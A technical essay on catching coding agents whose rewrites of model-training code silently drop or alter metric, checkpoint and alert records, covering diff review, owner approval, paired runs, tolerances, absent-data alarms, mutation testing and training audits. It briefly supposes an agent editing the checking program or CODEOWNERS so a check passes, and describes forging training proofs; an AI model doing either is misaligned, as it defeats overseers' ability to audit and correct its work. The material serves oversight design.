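Reviewing a real diff should be easier than this test if the agent has only deleted a line, because the diff marks the deletion. Fu and colleagues found that putting a marker wherever a line was missing raised scores by 35.7% on average. But if the agent has moved a block of code, the reviewing model has to work out which of the old lines is missing from the new block, which is close to the original test.

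Listing the items first may help a model too, according to a study of medical notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) asked language models to check notes written from recorded consultations. Each faulty note had a matching version without the fault, and they counted how often a model gave the faulty one the lower score. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight ways of setting up the check, models scored the faulty note lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained added or altered information, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing.

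Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not make the models useful at finding missing facts. Having a model first list the facts in the consultation and then check the note for each one worked better, but it still found only 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and raised a false alarm on 2.7% of the complete ones. A version that did everything in a single request found 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%.

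Code differs from medical notes, but the same division of work is easy to try. The parser lists the recording calls in the old version. For each call with no obvious match in the new version, the model answers a narrow question, such as "Does the new version still record the gradient norm, and how often?" Working from the parser's list ensures that no listed call is skipped, and the model can look for the record in places that the matching rules don't cover.

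Altered calls are a harder test because the call is present and the model has to notice that it is wrong. *Defects4Log*, by Wang, Li and Ding, collects 164 confirmed faults in logging code. In one of them, the database HBase measured a duration in milliseconds but labelled it as nanoseconds. The logged value is similarly wrong when a loss of 2.8 appears in the tracker as 0.7. The researchers gave four models the function containing each logging statement and asked what kind of fault, if any, the statement had.

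Average accuracy ranged from 12.4% for Qwen2.5-72B to 41.7% for DeepSeek-R1, and giving the models descriptions of typical faults raised the best result to 47.6%. Without those descriptions, three of the four models identified none of the 19 cases where the message contradicted the code. The models saw only one version of the code, so a reviewer who also has the old version should find such faults more easily. The benchmark contains only faulty statements, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

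*LogUpdater* (2024) combines a small classifier, trained on deliberately damaged logging statements, with a language model that checks the classifier's reports. On 516 real statements, half of them faulty, it had 72.5% precision and 55.2% recall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the highest F1 of the models given only instructions and a few examples, had 44.1% precision and 43.6% recall. The tool looks for misleading or badly written messages, so it would not detect that a message had been deleted.

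### How many reports are right

Most rewrites probably don't lose a recording call, so even a fairly accurate check can produce more false reports than true ones. Assume that a project makes 1,000 rewrites and that 20 of them lose a call that should have stayed. The check detects 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others:

- True reports: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- False reports: 980 × 0.05 = 49
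- Share of reports that are right: 18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%

In general, if p is the share of rewrites with a lost call, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of reports that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which uses both error rates from the medical study as an illustration.

| Assumption | True reports | False reports | Share right |
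|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| The check detects every lost call | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| False alarms fall to 1% | 18 | 9.8 | 65% |
| 100 rewrites lose a call instead of 20 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 24.6% detection and 2.7% false alarms, as in Fox and colleagues | 4.9 | 26.5 | 16% |

The share of reports that are right more than doubles if false alarms are cut to 1%, but barely rises if detection is perfect. *LogUpdater* shows that the false-alarm rate may need to be even lower. In a trial on 100,000 logging statements from previously unseen projects, the tool reported 149 as faulty, and two of the researchers agreed that 91 of these reports were right. The other 58 were fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 statements, but made up 39% of the reports. Nobody checked the statements that the tool did not report, so the number of faults it missed is unknown.

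Avoiding false alarms usually means missing more faults. The language model that checks the classifier's reports raised the tool's precision by 15 percentage points on the 516 statements but lowered its recall by 20.

The 5% assumed here is probably too low for some rewrites. When an agent moves the example loop to a ready-made trainer, all six recording calls may disappear from the code while the trainer takes over most of their work. The comparison would report six missing calls, when perhaps only the alert was lost. Targeted edits should cause far fewer false alarms, so it makes sense to measure the two kinds of rewrite separately.

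A precision of 27% may still be acceptable because each report names a particular call. If checking a report takes five minutes, 67 reports take about five and a half hours, or about 19 minutes for each lost call found. The greater danger is that people will stop reading the reports carefully when nearly three are false for every true one.

### Requiring an owner's approval

A project can also name an owner for each file that contains recording calls and require that person to approve any change to it. On GitHub, a file called `CODEOWNERS` lists who is responsible for each part of a repository, and the project can turn on a setting that blocks changes to listed files from being merged until an owner approves them.

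Requiring owners to approve every change to a file with a recording call takes a lot of time for training code. Recording calls are spread through the training loop, and an agent asked to make the program faster or tidier is likely to change that loop. If 300 of the 1,000 rewrites touch a file with a recording call and each approval takes ten minutes, the owners spend 50 hours on them, and developers have to wait whenever an owner is busy or away. An owner may also miss a deleted recording call, because they see the same diff as any other reviewer.

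Moving the recording functions into a separate file reduces the number of approvals. But an agent can still delete the line in the training loop that calls `track` without changing the file that defines it, so the file's owner never receives an approval request.

It may be better to store the list of recording calls in the repository and give it an owner. An automatic check rebuilds the list for every pull request and fails if the result differs from the stored copy. An agent that deletes the gradient-norm call must then also delete its line from the list, and the owner receives a request to approve the removal of `track, train/grad_norm, every 10 micro-batches`. The list should leave out file and function names so that moving a call doesn't require approval.

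With the 67 reports from the earlier calculation, approvals would take about 11 hours instead of 50, plus some time for each rewrite that adds a metric. The owner would also have to approve changes to the checking program and to `CODEOWNERS`, because an agent could otherwise make the check pass by editing either one.

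## Finding the change by comparing the records of two runs

Comparing the old and new code can miss a change that takes effect only when the program runs, such as a new default in a library. Developers can catch many of these changes with a paired run, which means running both versions briefly under the same conditions and comparing their records.

### Setting up the pair

Both runs need the same data, settings and random seed (the number a program uses to generate its random choices). Each version of the code should run with the library versions specified in its own files. If both used the newer library, a changed default would affect both runs equally and the comparison would not show it.

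A stand-in for the tracker, like the one in the proposed experiment on coding agents, can write the name, step and value of every metric to a file. The project adds the saved configurations, checkpoints and alerts, and then compares four things:

1. **Metric names.** A name that appears only in the old run belongs to a metric that the agent deleted or renamed.
2. **Number of points under each name.** The early exit that skips half of the loss records turns 100 points into 50.
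3. **Step values.** A run that ends at step 250 instead of 1,000 probably counts something else.
4. **Metric values.** A loss of 0.7 where the old run has 2.8 suggests that the new code divides it by 4.

The paired run should keep the real run's gradient accumulation, varied text lengths and logging interval, because changing them can hide these faults. Developers may turn off gradient accumulation to make a test faster, but with one micro-batch per update, the number of updates equals the number of micro-batches, and dividing the loss by the number of accumulation steps has no effect. Texts of equal length hide a wrong average. Recording the loss every 4 micro-batches instead of every 10 would hide the early exit, which skips only micro-batches whose numbers are not multiples of 4.

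The paired run also has to be long enough to produce the records being compared. The example loop saves its first checkpoint at micro-batch 500, but a large training run may take hours to reach its first evaluation. If the checkpoint and evaluation intervals are in a configuration file, the project can shorten them for both versions. It then has to compare the real intervals separately, because the paired run no longer uses them.

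### The example loop with a new step counter

In the constructed example from earlier, the agent's rewrite counts updates instead of micro-batches but leaves the intervals at 10, 250 and 500, even though the loop makes only 250 updates.

| Record | Points, old run | Points, new run | Steps, old run | Steps, new run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 1 | 1 | start | start |
| `train/loss` | 100 | 25 | 10, 20, ... 1,000 | 10, 20, ... 250 |
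| `train/grad_norm` | 100 | 25 | 10, 20, ... 1,000 | 10, 20, ... 250 |
| `val/loss` | 4 | 1 | 250, 500, 750, 1,000 | 250 |
| Checkpoint | 2 | 0 | 500, 1,000 | none |
| Alert | 0 | 0 | none | none |

All the metric names match, so comparing only the names would reveal nothing wrong with the metrics. Comparing values at the same step number would be misleading, because at step 250 the old run evaluates a model that has had 62 updates, while the new run evaluates the finished model, which has had 250.

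When the new step numbers are multiplied by 4, the 25 new losses match the old losses at micro-batches 40, 80 and so on up to 1,000, and the single new evaluation matches the last of the four old ones. This suggests that the agent changed the records but not the training. A comparison program could try this kind of conversion whenever one run's final step number is a whole multiple of the other's.

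The agent might also have adjusted the intervals. Evaluating every 62 updates and saving a checkpoint every 125 would give four evaluations and two checkpoints, as in the old run. The step values would still differ, since the last evaluation would be at step 248 instead of 1,000.

### Why identical runs give different values

Two runs of the same code with the same seed can record slightly different values, partly because the order of additions affects how the computer rounds the result. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸. In single precision, a common 32-bit number format, the answer is 0, because rounding discards the small number when it is added to the large one. Subtracting 10⁸ from 10⁸ first gives the correct answer, 10⁻⁶.

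A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors, which may add their parts in whatever order they finish. Qiang and colleagues measured the effect on attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. They computed the same gradient ten times and recorded the largest deviation in any entry each time. These deviations averaged 0.00049 when each token could use only earlier tokens, as in most language models, and 0.00024 when it could use all of them. Both averages were 0 when the order of addition was fixed. Fixing the order can slow this part of the calculation by up to 37.9%, because the processors have to wait for each other.

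Two runs can also differ because they read the data in different orders. *UniMaia* (2026), a study of chess-playing models, found nearly identical loss curves when it repeated a run in the same environment. Runs on a local machine and on a university server differed more, despite using the same seeds, probably because the two systems read the data in different orders. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the number of parallel workers in a conventional data loader also changes the order of the batches.

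Donaghy and colleagues distinguish between determinism, which is getting the same result again on the same machine, and reproducibility, which is getting it on different hardware. Even with the same seed, a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU generate different random numbers. Their system gives identical results on all three, but training with it took about five times as long as with optimised PyTorch. A paired run needs only determinism, because both versions can run on the same machine.

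PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the library's documentation, explains how to get close to this. PyTorch doesn't guarantee identical results across its own releases or across platforms, but these settings remove many of the differences on one machine:

```python
random.seed(0)                              # Python's random numbers
numpy.random.seed(0)                        # NumPy's
torch.manual_seed(0)                        # PyTorch's, on CPU and GPU
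torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False      # no speed contest between algorithms
torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)    # fixed order, or an error
```

The fourth line turns off a feature that times several algorithms and picks the fastest, which may differ between runs. The last line makes PyTorch use deterministic algorithms where they exist and raise an error for operations known to lack one. Adding `warn_only=True` turns the error into a warning, but the faster versions of attention will still use their usual non-deterministic calculation. Programs that load data in several processes also need to seed each process.

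With enough control, the differences between runs can disappear. *GzDRL* (2026), a system for training robot controllers in simulation, produced identical models in five runs with the same seed. With different seeds, the standard deviation of the final score was 7.05% of the mean. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, as deterministic from end to end.

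### Setting a tolerance

If the old code is deterministic and the agent only moved code between files, the values should match exactly and the tolerance can be zero. But a legitimate optimisation may add the same numbers in a different order or draw random numbers in a different sequence, so the new version can give slightly different values even if it is also deterministic.

If the old code is not deterministic, the project can run it several times with the same seed and measure how much each value varies, even if the cause is unknown. *Evaluation design conditions the expert-vs-auto MeSH gap* (2026), a study of text classifiers, found that two runs of an identical command gave different results. Turning off the processor optimisations suspected of causing the difference did not remove it, so the researchers measured the spread of repeated runs instead.

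Suppose that k runs of the old code give a mean m and a standard deviation s for one value. If the values follow a normal distribution, a new run of equivalent code should give a value x that satisfies

|x − m| ≤ t · s · √(1 + 1/k)

in 95% of cases. The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom and allows for the fact that a few runs give only a rough estimate of s. The tolerance is about 5.0s with three repeats, 3.0s with five and 2.4s with ten.

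For example, five runs of the old code might record losses of 2.800, 2.801, 2.802, 2.803 and 2.804 at micro-batch 500. The mean is 2.802 and s is about 0.0016, so the tolerance is about 0.005 and a new value of 2.806 would pass. Most of the earlier examples of altered losses would fail by a wide margin, including the drop from 2.8 to 0.7 and the value of 2.4 from a single process. But if an agent dropped one of 500 validation batches, the average might move by only 0.001, which is within the tolerance.

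The formula applies to one value at a time, and a healthy run of the example loop has 204 values. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a correct rewrite would produce about ten false alarms. One remedy is to find, for each metric, the largest gap between any two old runs at any step, and set the tolerance at twice that gap. The factor of two is a judgement, and a project can adjust it after seeing how often correct rewrites fail.

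Differences between seeds give a wider tolerance, which suits a rewrite that deliberately changes the data order. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) trained a 125-million-parameter language model with three seeds for each of four optimisers. The validation losses were between 3.29 and 3.41, with a standard deviation across seeds of at most 0.006. *LUMA* (2026) shows how to turn a standard deviation into a limit on the difference between two single runs. On one image-labelling task, its accuracy measure had an average standard deviation of 0.49 points, so two runs would differ by more than 1.4 points in only about 5% of cases. This limit is the standard deviation multiplied by 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8. The same calculation gives a limit of about 0.017 for the language model, which would still catch a loss of 2.5 in place of 2.9.

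Both calculations assume a normal distribution. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each and found that the results were often not normally distributed. Some runs did far worse than the rest, especially in time-series forecasting. Most studies of this kind use only three to ten runs, which can easily miss such outliers. The finding concerns final performance across different seeds, so it counts less against tolerances based on the first few hundred steps with the same seed. Still, it is a good reason to rerun a comparison that fails narrowly before attributing the failure to the rewrite.

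A tolerance can also be too loose. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) note in *TTrace* that developers often accept a difference of a few per cent between two training curves. The loss of one faulty program they tested took more than 4,000 iterations, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3% from that of a correct program. Their tool found the fault in 54 seconds by comparing the intermediate results of a single iteration.

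To set its thresholds, the tool runs the correct program twice, the second time with random changes to the input about the size of a rounding error. The difference between the runs shows how much the model amplifies rounding errors. This also works for deterministic code, where repeating the run with identical input would give a tolerance of zero, and the tool would then reject any optimisation that changes the order of addition. But the tool compares calculations, so it would not detect a deleted gradient-norm record on its own.

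### A list of expected records

Once the project has a trusted run of the old code, it can write down which records the run should leave and check every later run against the list. If the list gives rules instead of fixed totals, it works for runs of any length. For the example loop, the number of micro-batches completed, N, determines how many records there should be:

| Record | Expected number | After 730 micro-batches | Condition on the value |
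|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 1 | 1 | all settings present |
| `train/loss` | N/10, rounded down | 73 | between 1.5 and 12 |
| `train/grad_norm` | N/10, rounded down | 73 | greater than 0 |
| `val/loss` | N/250, rounded down | 2 | between 1.5 and 12 |
| Checkpoint | N/500, rounded down | 1 | file opens |

If a run crashes after micro-batch 730, someone can check whether it wrote all 150 records due by then. The limits on the values are invented and would depend on the model. A minimum of 1.5 would catch the loss of 0.7, which a check for high losses alone would miss.

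Monitoring software can't work out the list of expected records by itself. Robust Perception explains in a post about Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring system, that the software can't determine which sets of measurements are meant to exist, so users need a separate alert for each job that might disappear. Someone has to be responsible for the list of expected records, as for the list of recording calls.

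### Alarms on absent data

An ordinary alarm checks only the values it receives, so the earlier alert for a `val/loss` above 3.5 does not fire if an agent deletes the evaluation hook. An absent-data alarm fires when an expected value does not arrive.

| What happens | Alarm on values above 3.5 | Alarm on absent data |
|---|---|---|
| `val/loss` rises to 3.9 | goes off | silent |
| The agent deletes the evaluation hook | silent | goes off |
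| The agent renames `val/loss` to `eval_loss` | silent | goes off |
| The program records a quarter of the loss | silent | silent |

Grafana, a program that draws charts and sends alerts, treats a query that returns no data differently from one where only some of the series are missing, according to its documentation. By default, it sends an alert when a query returns no data. When only some series are missing, it keeps their last alert state for two evaluation intervals and then resets it to normal. If a missing series had an active alert, Grafana also sends a message that the alert has resolved.

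This default makes sense for web services, where servers are often added and removed, but it could mislead a team that trains models. Suppose one alarm covers the validation losses on code, news and books, and the loss on news is too high. If the team restarts training with a rewritten program that no longer evaluates on news, Grafana could report the problem as solved. The message includes a note that the series is missing, but a busy reader may overlook it.

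Grafana also gives a Prometheus query that finds any series present in the past 24 hours but absent for the past 10 minutes. For training, this would flag every run that finished normally, and after a day it would stop flagging a metric that a rewrite had removed. Checking against the list avoids both problems. Measuring the delay in micro-batches instead of minutes would also keep a slow run from triggering the alarm.

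Rare events need different treatment because a run normally produces no alerts for them. PromLabs' *Dealing with Missing Time Series in Prometheus* (2023) describes a similar problem with counters that have labels, such as the type of operation, which do not exist until the first event. A counter without labels can start at zero. A training program could count how many times it checks whether the loss is a valid number. In the example, this count should reach 1,000, so a missing count would show that the agent had deleted the whole check. The count would not change if the agent deleted only the line that sends the alert.

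### Testing the check by deleting each call

Developers can test how well their check works by deliberately adding faults to the code. In mutation testing, they make many copies of a program, each with one small fault, and count how many faults their tests detect. *torchtest2* (2026) uses this method to evaluate tools that check PyTorch models, adding silent bugs to correct models and recording which tools detect them.

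Ordinary mutation testing is little help with recording calls. Google's version, described in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021), skips logging statements because faults in them rarely lead to useful tests. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) examined an industrial program with 11,424 unit tests and found 14 methods that the tests ran but that had no effect on the results. Typical examples are methods that write logs or store unused metadata. The project therefore has to write its own mutations.

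For the example loop, it makes six copies of the old code, deletes a different recording call from each, and compares each copy's records with those of the intact code. The score is

mutation score = deletions detected / deletions made

In a healthy run, the comparison detects every deletion except that of the alert, which leaves no records either way. The score is 5/6, or 83%. It depends on how long the runs are:

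| Run | Deletions detected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 micro-batches | configuration, loss, gradient norm | 3/6 = 50% |
| 250 micro-batches | the same and the evaluation | 4/6 = 67% |
| 500 micro-batches | the same and the checkpoint | 5/6 = 83% |
| 1,000 micro-batches | the same five | 5/6 = 83% |
| 500 micro-batches, and 40 with an invalid loss | all six | 6/6 = 100% |

Doubling the run from 500 to 1,000 micro-batches does not reveal the change, but a second run of only 40 does, because the test multiplies the loss at micro-batch 30 by NaN (not a number). The intact code sends an alert at that micro-batch. The update at micro-batch 32 then spreads the NaN to the parameters, so the code sends another alert at every micro-batch from 33 to 40. It sends nine alerts in total, while the damaged copy sends none. The comparison must treat two NaN values as equal, because NaN does not equal itself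 in standard computer arithmetic.

Deletions are the easiest faults to detect. A check that compared only names and the number of points would also score 83%, but it would miss a loss divided by 4 or an evaluation with dropout left on. The project should add such alterations to the six deletions and report their score separately, because a high score on deletions could hide a failure to compare values.

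### What a short run cannot reach

Some recording calls run only late in training or after something goes wrong. A program might evaluate the finished model on a large test set, or send an alert when the disk fills up after a week. The team can test some of these cases by creating the conditions artificially, as with the invalid loss, but only if someone thinks of them. Checking the full run against the list of expected records can catch a missing late evaluation, but by then the team may have paid for most of the training.

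Other faults appear only when the code runs on several processes. With one process, the average loss across processes equals that process's own loss, so the paired runs log the same value even if an agent has removed the averaging. Two processes with different data are enough to reveal this change. Failures that depend on hundreds of GPUs are much harder to reproduce.

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes such a failure in BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model trained on 384 GPUs. Copies of the parameters that should have been identical drifted apart on different GPUs, while the loss curve looked normal. The BLOOM team took ten days to notice and four more to find and fix the cause. A short run on one GPU could not have shown the drift, because there would have been no second copy to compare.

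Jiang and colleagues built a tool, TrainCheck, that learns rules from correct training runs and checks them during a new run. It detected 18 of 20 real silent errors they had reproduced. Two members of the group argue in *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) that the usual training metrics are too coarse and noisy to reveal many errors, so a rewrite can preserve every existing record and still leave a team unable to see that training has gone wrong.

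A short test can also miss faulty hardware. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), a study from ByteDance, found that defective GPUs often passed general stress tests but gave wrong results on particular training data. The company's diagnostic system reruns the exact program and data that triggered a failure. Running the original and rewritten code on a few healthy GPUs would not trigger an alert for such a fault, so the comparison could not show whether the alert still worked.

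## What lost or altered records do to the audit of a training run

A paired run can miss a fault, and many teams will not do one at all. The training run then goes ahead, and months later an auditor has to work from whatever it recorded. The auditor could be a customer, an outside firm or a colleague trying to explain a problem in the finished model. To reconstruct the run, this person has to establish six things:

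| What the auditor must establish | Record that supports it | How a rewrite could damage it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Commit identifier and library versions | The run no longer saves the identifier |
| Data | Hash of each data file, order of the batches | The configuration names only a folder, whose contents have since changed |
| Settings | Saved configuration, including the random seed | `save_config` is gone |
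| Compute | Number and type of GPUs, running time, number of steps | The step counter now counts updates |
| Evaluations | Scores with step numbers, and the checkpoints they belong to | The scores come from a model with dropout left on |
| Incidents | Alerts, error messages, restarts | The check for an invalid loss is gone |

A commit identifier names one saved version of the code in a version control system such as Git. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash.

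Auditors need a separate record of the training data because they cannot get one from the finished model. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Data Trail* that a model's parameters do not link back to the training data, and that earlier versions of a dataset can become inaccessible as people edit it. With a hash of the original files, an auditor could detect that the files had changed since training, but could not recover the originals.

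### What an auditor can recover

The harm from a lost record depends on what else survives. An auditor can recompute some records from a checkpoint and recover others only by replay (rerunning part of the training from a saved state), but the rest are permanently lost.

| Lost record | How to get it back | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation score at a step with a checkpoint | Load the checkpoint and evaluate it | One evaluation, with the original validation data and evaluation code |
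| Loss or gradient norm at a given step, or an evaluation score between checkpoints | Replay the training from the last checkpoint before that step | Up to one checkpoint interval of training, with the same batches and random numbers |
| An alert that never went out, or a model state that the program never saved and a replay cannot reproduce | Not possible | |

An auditor can sometimes infer that an alert should have been sent. If the loss in the example run became invalid at micro-batch 730, every later loss record would be invalid too. But the auditor would discover this too late to stop the run at that point. Replaying the run on other machines is also unlikely to reproduce an alert about a failing disk or an overheating GPU.

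### The example run without evaluations or checkpoints

Suppose an agent deletes only the evaluation hook, so the run leaves 203 of its 207 records. The auditor can load the checkpoints from micro-batches 500 and 1,000 and recompute their evaluation scores with the old `evaluate` function from version control.

The scores at 250 and 750 take more work. The optimiser updates the parameters only at every fourth micro-batch, so they last changed at micro-batches 248 and 748. The auditor has to replay 248 micro-batches from the start of the run and another 248 from the checkpoint at 500, which takes about half the compute of the original run.

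Without the validation losses that are harder to recover, an auditor could misread the run. Suppose the four losses would have been 3.4, 3.1, 2.9 and 3.1. Only the second and fourth are easy to recover, and because both are 3.1, the model would seem to have stopped improving halfway through. In fact, it would have kept improving until at least micro-batch 750 and then got worse, perhaps because it had begun to memorise its training data.

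If the checkpoints are gone as well, 201 records remain: the configuration, 100 losses and 100 gradient norms. If a separate script saved the finished model, the auditor can still evaluate it, but computing the other three scores means replaying 748 micro-batches from the start. For a run that cost $10 million, the replay would cost about $7.5 million, so few auditors would attempt it.

The replay also has to be exact. If the program is not deterministic, the auditor gets a model similar to the one that existed at micro-batch 500, and its score is only an estimate of the original model's score. Comparing the replay's losses with the 100 recorded losses would show roughly how close the two runs are. Checkpoints limit the drift because each replay can start from a state that the original run reached.

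### Proof-of-Learning

Replay can also test whether a run happened as its records claim. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted developers to be able to prove that they had done the work of training a model, for instance in a dispute over a stolen one. Their training program records four things:

- the model's parameters every k steps
- which examples were in each batch
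- a hash of those examples
- the settings in force at each step, such as the learning rate

The verifier begins with the starting parameters. If the developer says that they were random, a statistical test checks whether they fit the claimed distribution. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs its own proof. The verifier then measures how far the parameters moved between each saved state and the next, selects the Q largest movements in each epoch, and replays those stretches of k steps. A stretch passes if

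d(W′, W) ≤ δ

W denotes the parameters saved at the end of the stretch, W′ the parameters the replay reaches, and d the distance between them. The tolerance δ allows for differences in hardware and software. Jia and colleagues check the largest updates because honest updates tend to be small, and a forger's errors should be easiest to detect in large ones.

In each epoch, the verifier must repeat Q × k steps, where Q is the number of replays and k is the number of steps between saved states. With 10,000 steps in an epoch, a saved state every 100 steps and five replays, the verifier repeats 500 steps, or 5% of the training. Saving the state less often takes less storage but makes every replay longer.

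The method from Jia and colleagues only adds logging to training, so a rewrite can break its proof just as it can break any other record. If an agent deletes the line that saves the batch contents, the model trains as before and the saved states are intact, but the verifier can no longer tell which examples to use in the replay. This is an inference from the method's design, as Jia and colleagues did not study rewrites.

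Later research showed that a dishonest developer can produce a false record that passes the check using fewer resources than honest training requires. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) and *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) both describe this weakness. Broadly, the verifier replays only part of the run and accepts near matches, and the original scheme gives the developer a lot of freedom in choosing the starting parameters and the data. These attacks require intent, so they matter less to a team investigating its own agent's mistake than to an auditor who has reason to distrust the developer.

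### Verifying the training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the harder problem of establishing that a model was trained on the data its developer reports. The developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the training data, code, settings and checkpoints. The method adds two safeguards.

The first safeguard ties the random seed to the training data. The developer hashes every training example, combines the hashes with a freely chosen number, and hashes the result to get the seed. The seed determines both the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Changing one character in one text gives a completely different order, which makes it very hard to train a model on forbidden data and then find a harmless dataset that fits the same checkpoints. An agent that replaced this calculation with `seed = 0` would remove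 this protection, and the model would still train normally.

The second safeguard uses the fact that a model briefly does better on texts it has just seen. For a text d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define

memorisation(d, W) = average validation loss at W − loss on d at W

Suppose a checkpoint has a loss of 3.00 on validation data and 2.99 on the texts that come next in the training order. At the following checkpoint, these losses are 2.95 and 2.88. The gap between the two losses measures memorisation, and its rise from 0.01 to 0.07 suggests that the model trained on those texts between the two checkpoints. The verifier can run this test on 1% of the data, and the new checks together take about 1.3% as much compute as the training.

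This test does not use the run's own loss records, so it could help an auditor even if a rewrite had deleted all of them. But checking the data order requires at least two checkpoints per pass through the data. If the example run is a single pass, its checkpoints at 500 and 1,000 are just enough. An agent that doubled the interval to save disk space would leave only one checkpoint, and the check would no longer work.

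Choi and colleagues tried the method on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps over 18,000 steps. They also tried it on published checkpoints of other models with up to a billion parameters. It detected made-up checkpoints and runs spliced together from two others. The memorisation test cannot detect undisclosed extra data, because the verifier does not know which texts to test. Replaying stretches of the training run can detect it, but a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches may go undetected if the verifier misses those stretches. The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the data is not known before training begins.

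### What a replay needs from a checkpoint

A checkpoint that holds only the model's parameters is enough for an evaluation but usually not for an exact replay. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) also save the optimiser's state, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator, the step counters and the position in the data. The example loop saves only the model and the optimiser, so if it uses dropout, a replay from micro-batch 500 would draw different random numbers than the original run did and diverge from it.

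An agent could shorten `save_checkpoint(model, optimizer)` to `save_checkpoint(model)`. With Adam, a common optimiser that keeps two extra values for each parameter, this would shrink the checkpoints to about a third of their size if all the values have the same precision. Evaluating the checkpoints would still give the right scores. But an auditor who needed the exact loss from micro-batch 730 would have to replay the run from the beginning instead of from the checkpoint at 500.

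*ReplayAudit* is a system for clients who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The company first hands over hashes of its records, which would reveal any later edit. The auditor then chooses which steps to replay, partly at random and partly by looking for unusual losses and parameter updates. Xia and colleagues tested it on a 100-step run of a 7-billion-parameter model with a checkpoint every five steps. They planted a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51.

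The random audit selected ten steps. It accepted the first seven it checked, then rejected step 35, where the update size was 0 in the record and about 0.085 in the replay. The audit stopped there. Separate targeted checks also rejected steps 19 and 51. Training had taken 363 seconds and the audit took 145, so in this short run, checking even a few steps took a long time relative to training.

If an auditor picks s of N steps at random and m of them are faulty, the probability of picking at least one faulty step is

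1 − C(N − m, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 10 of 200 steps, the probability is 5% for one faulty step, 23% for five and 41% for ten. A faulty rewrite often affects every value of a metric, so a single step could be enough to find it, provided that the auditor calculates the metric independently.

The loss and update records also help the auditor decide where to look. In a test on a smaller model with five faulty learning rates, using the records cut the median audit time by 49% compared with choosing steps purely at random. With five skipped updates, which did not stand out in the records, using them made the audit 38% longer. Xia and colleagues set the number of steps to check using faults they already knew about, so a real auditor could not count on saving this much time.

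Training curves are weak evidence on their own. Nguyen and colleagues fabricated runs that reused real gradient statistics, and none of the statistical detectors they tried could distinguish these from real runs, though replaying random segments could. If 10% of the segments are fabricated and the auditor replays 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one fabricated segment is at least 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The models had no more than 500,000 parameters, but the result suggests that losing checkpoints, which replay requires, harms an audit more than losing a curve.

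Donaghy and colleagues object that schemes based on sampling can miss a backdoor, which may take only a few training examples to insert. They instead make every step of a run open to exact replay. They released the dataset, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps, and designed the system so that many volunteers could each check a few steps. This may be impractical for most companies. According to *OVIG* (2026), exact replay is difficult to deploy in optimised training, and cryptographic proofs of training still take a lot of computation for large models. In tests by Xia and colleagues, recording a replayable run added 13% to 50% to the training time of a 7-billion-parameter model.

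| Method | What the run has to record | How the verifier uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Parameters every k steps, batch contents, data hashes, settings | Replays the largest updates |
| Choi and colleagues | Data and its order, code, settings, seeds, checkpoints | Tests memorisation and replays suspicious stretches |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gradient statistics for every batch, checkpoints with optimiser state and batch order | Compares the statistics with a reference run and replays random segments |
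| Xia and colleagues | Loss, update size and learning rate at every step, complete checkpoints | Replays a sample of steps |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Dataset, code, complete state of the data stream, a checkpoint every 100 steps | Replays any step and requires an exact match |

### Records made outside the training code

Arguably, silent changes do little harm to an audit because other systems keep their own records, which an agent editing the training program normally doesn't change. Version control stores the code before and after the rewrite, so an auditor can see which recording call disappeared and when. The job scheduler, which assigns programs to machines, records when the run started and stopped and which GPUs it used. The storage system records the time and size of every file, and hardware counters track how busy and how hot each GPU was.

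For some questions, such records are better than the run's own. Suppose that the scheduler shows 1,000 GPUs running for 240 hours, and that each performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The total is

1,000 × 240 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ operations

An auditor can make this estimate even if the rewritten program miscounts its steps. The scheduler can also reveal a crash or restart that the program failed to report, and storage records can show that somebody deleted a checkpoint.

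But version control doesn't show what happened when the code ran. The run may have used edits that nobody committed, settings typed on the command line, or an environment variable that sent the metrics elsewhere. The auditor also needs to know which version of the code ran. If the program used to save the commit identifier with its configuration and an agent deleted that call, the auditor may have to guess the version from the dates.

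The outside records also don't show what the model learned. A GPU can be just as busy when the loss is invalid as when it is falling. If the evaluation hook is gone, an auditor can't recover the validation loss at micro-batch 750 from temperature readings or file sizes.

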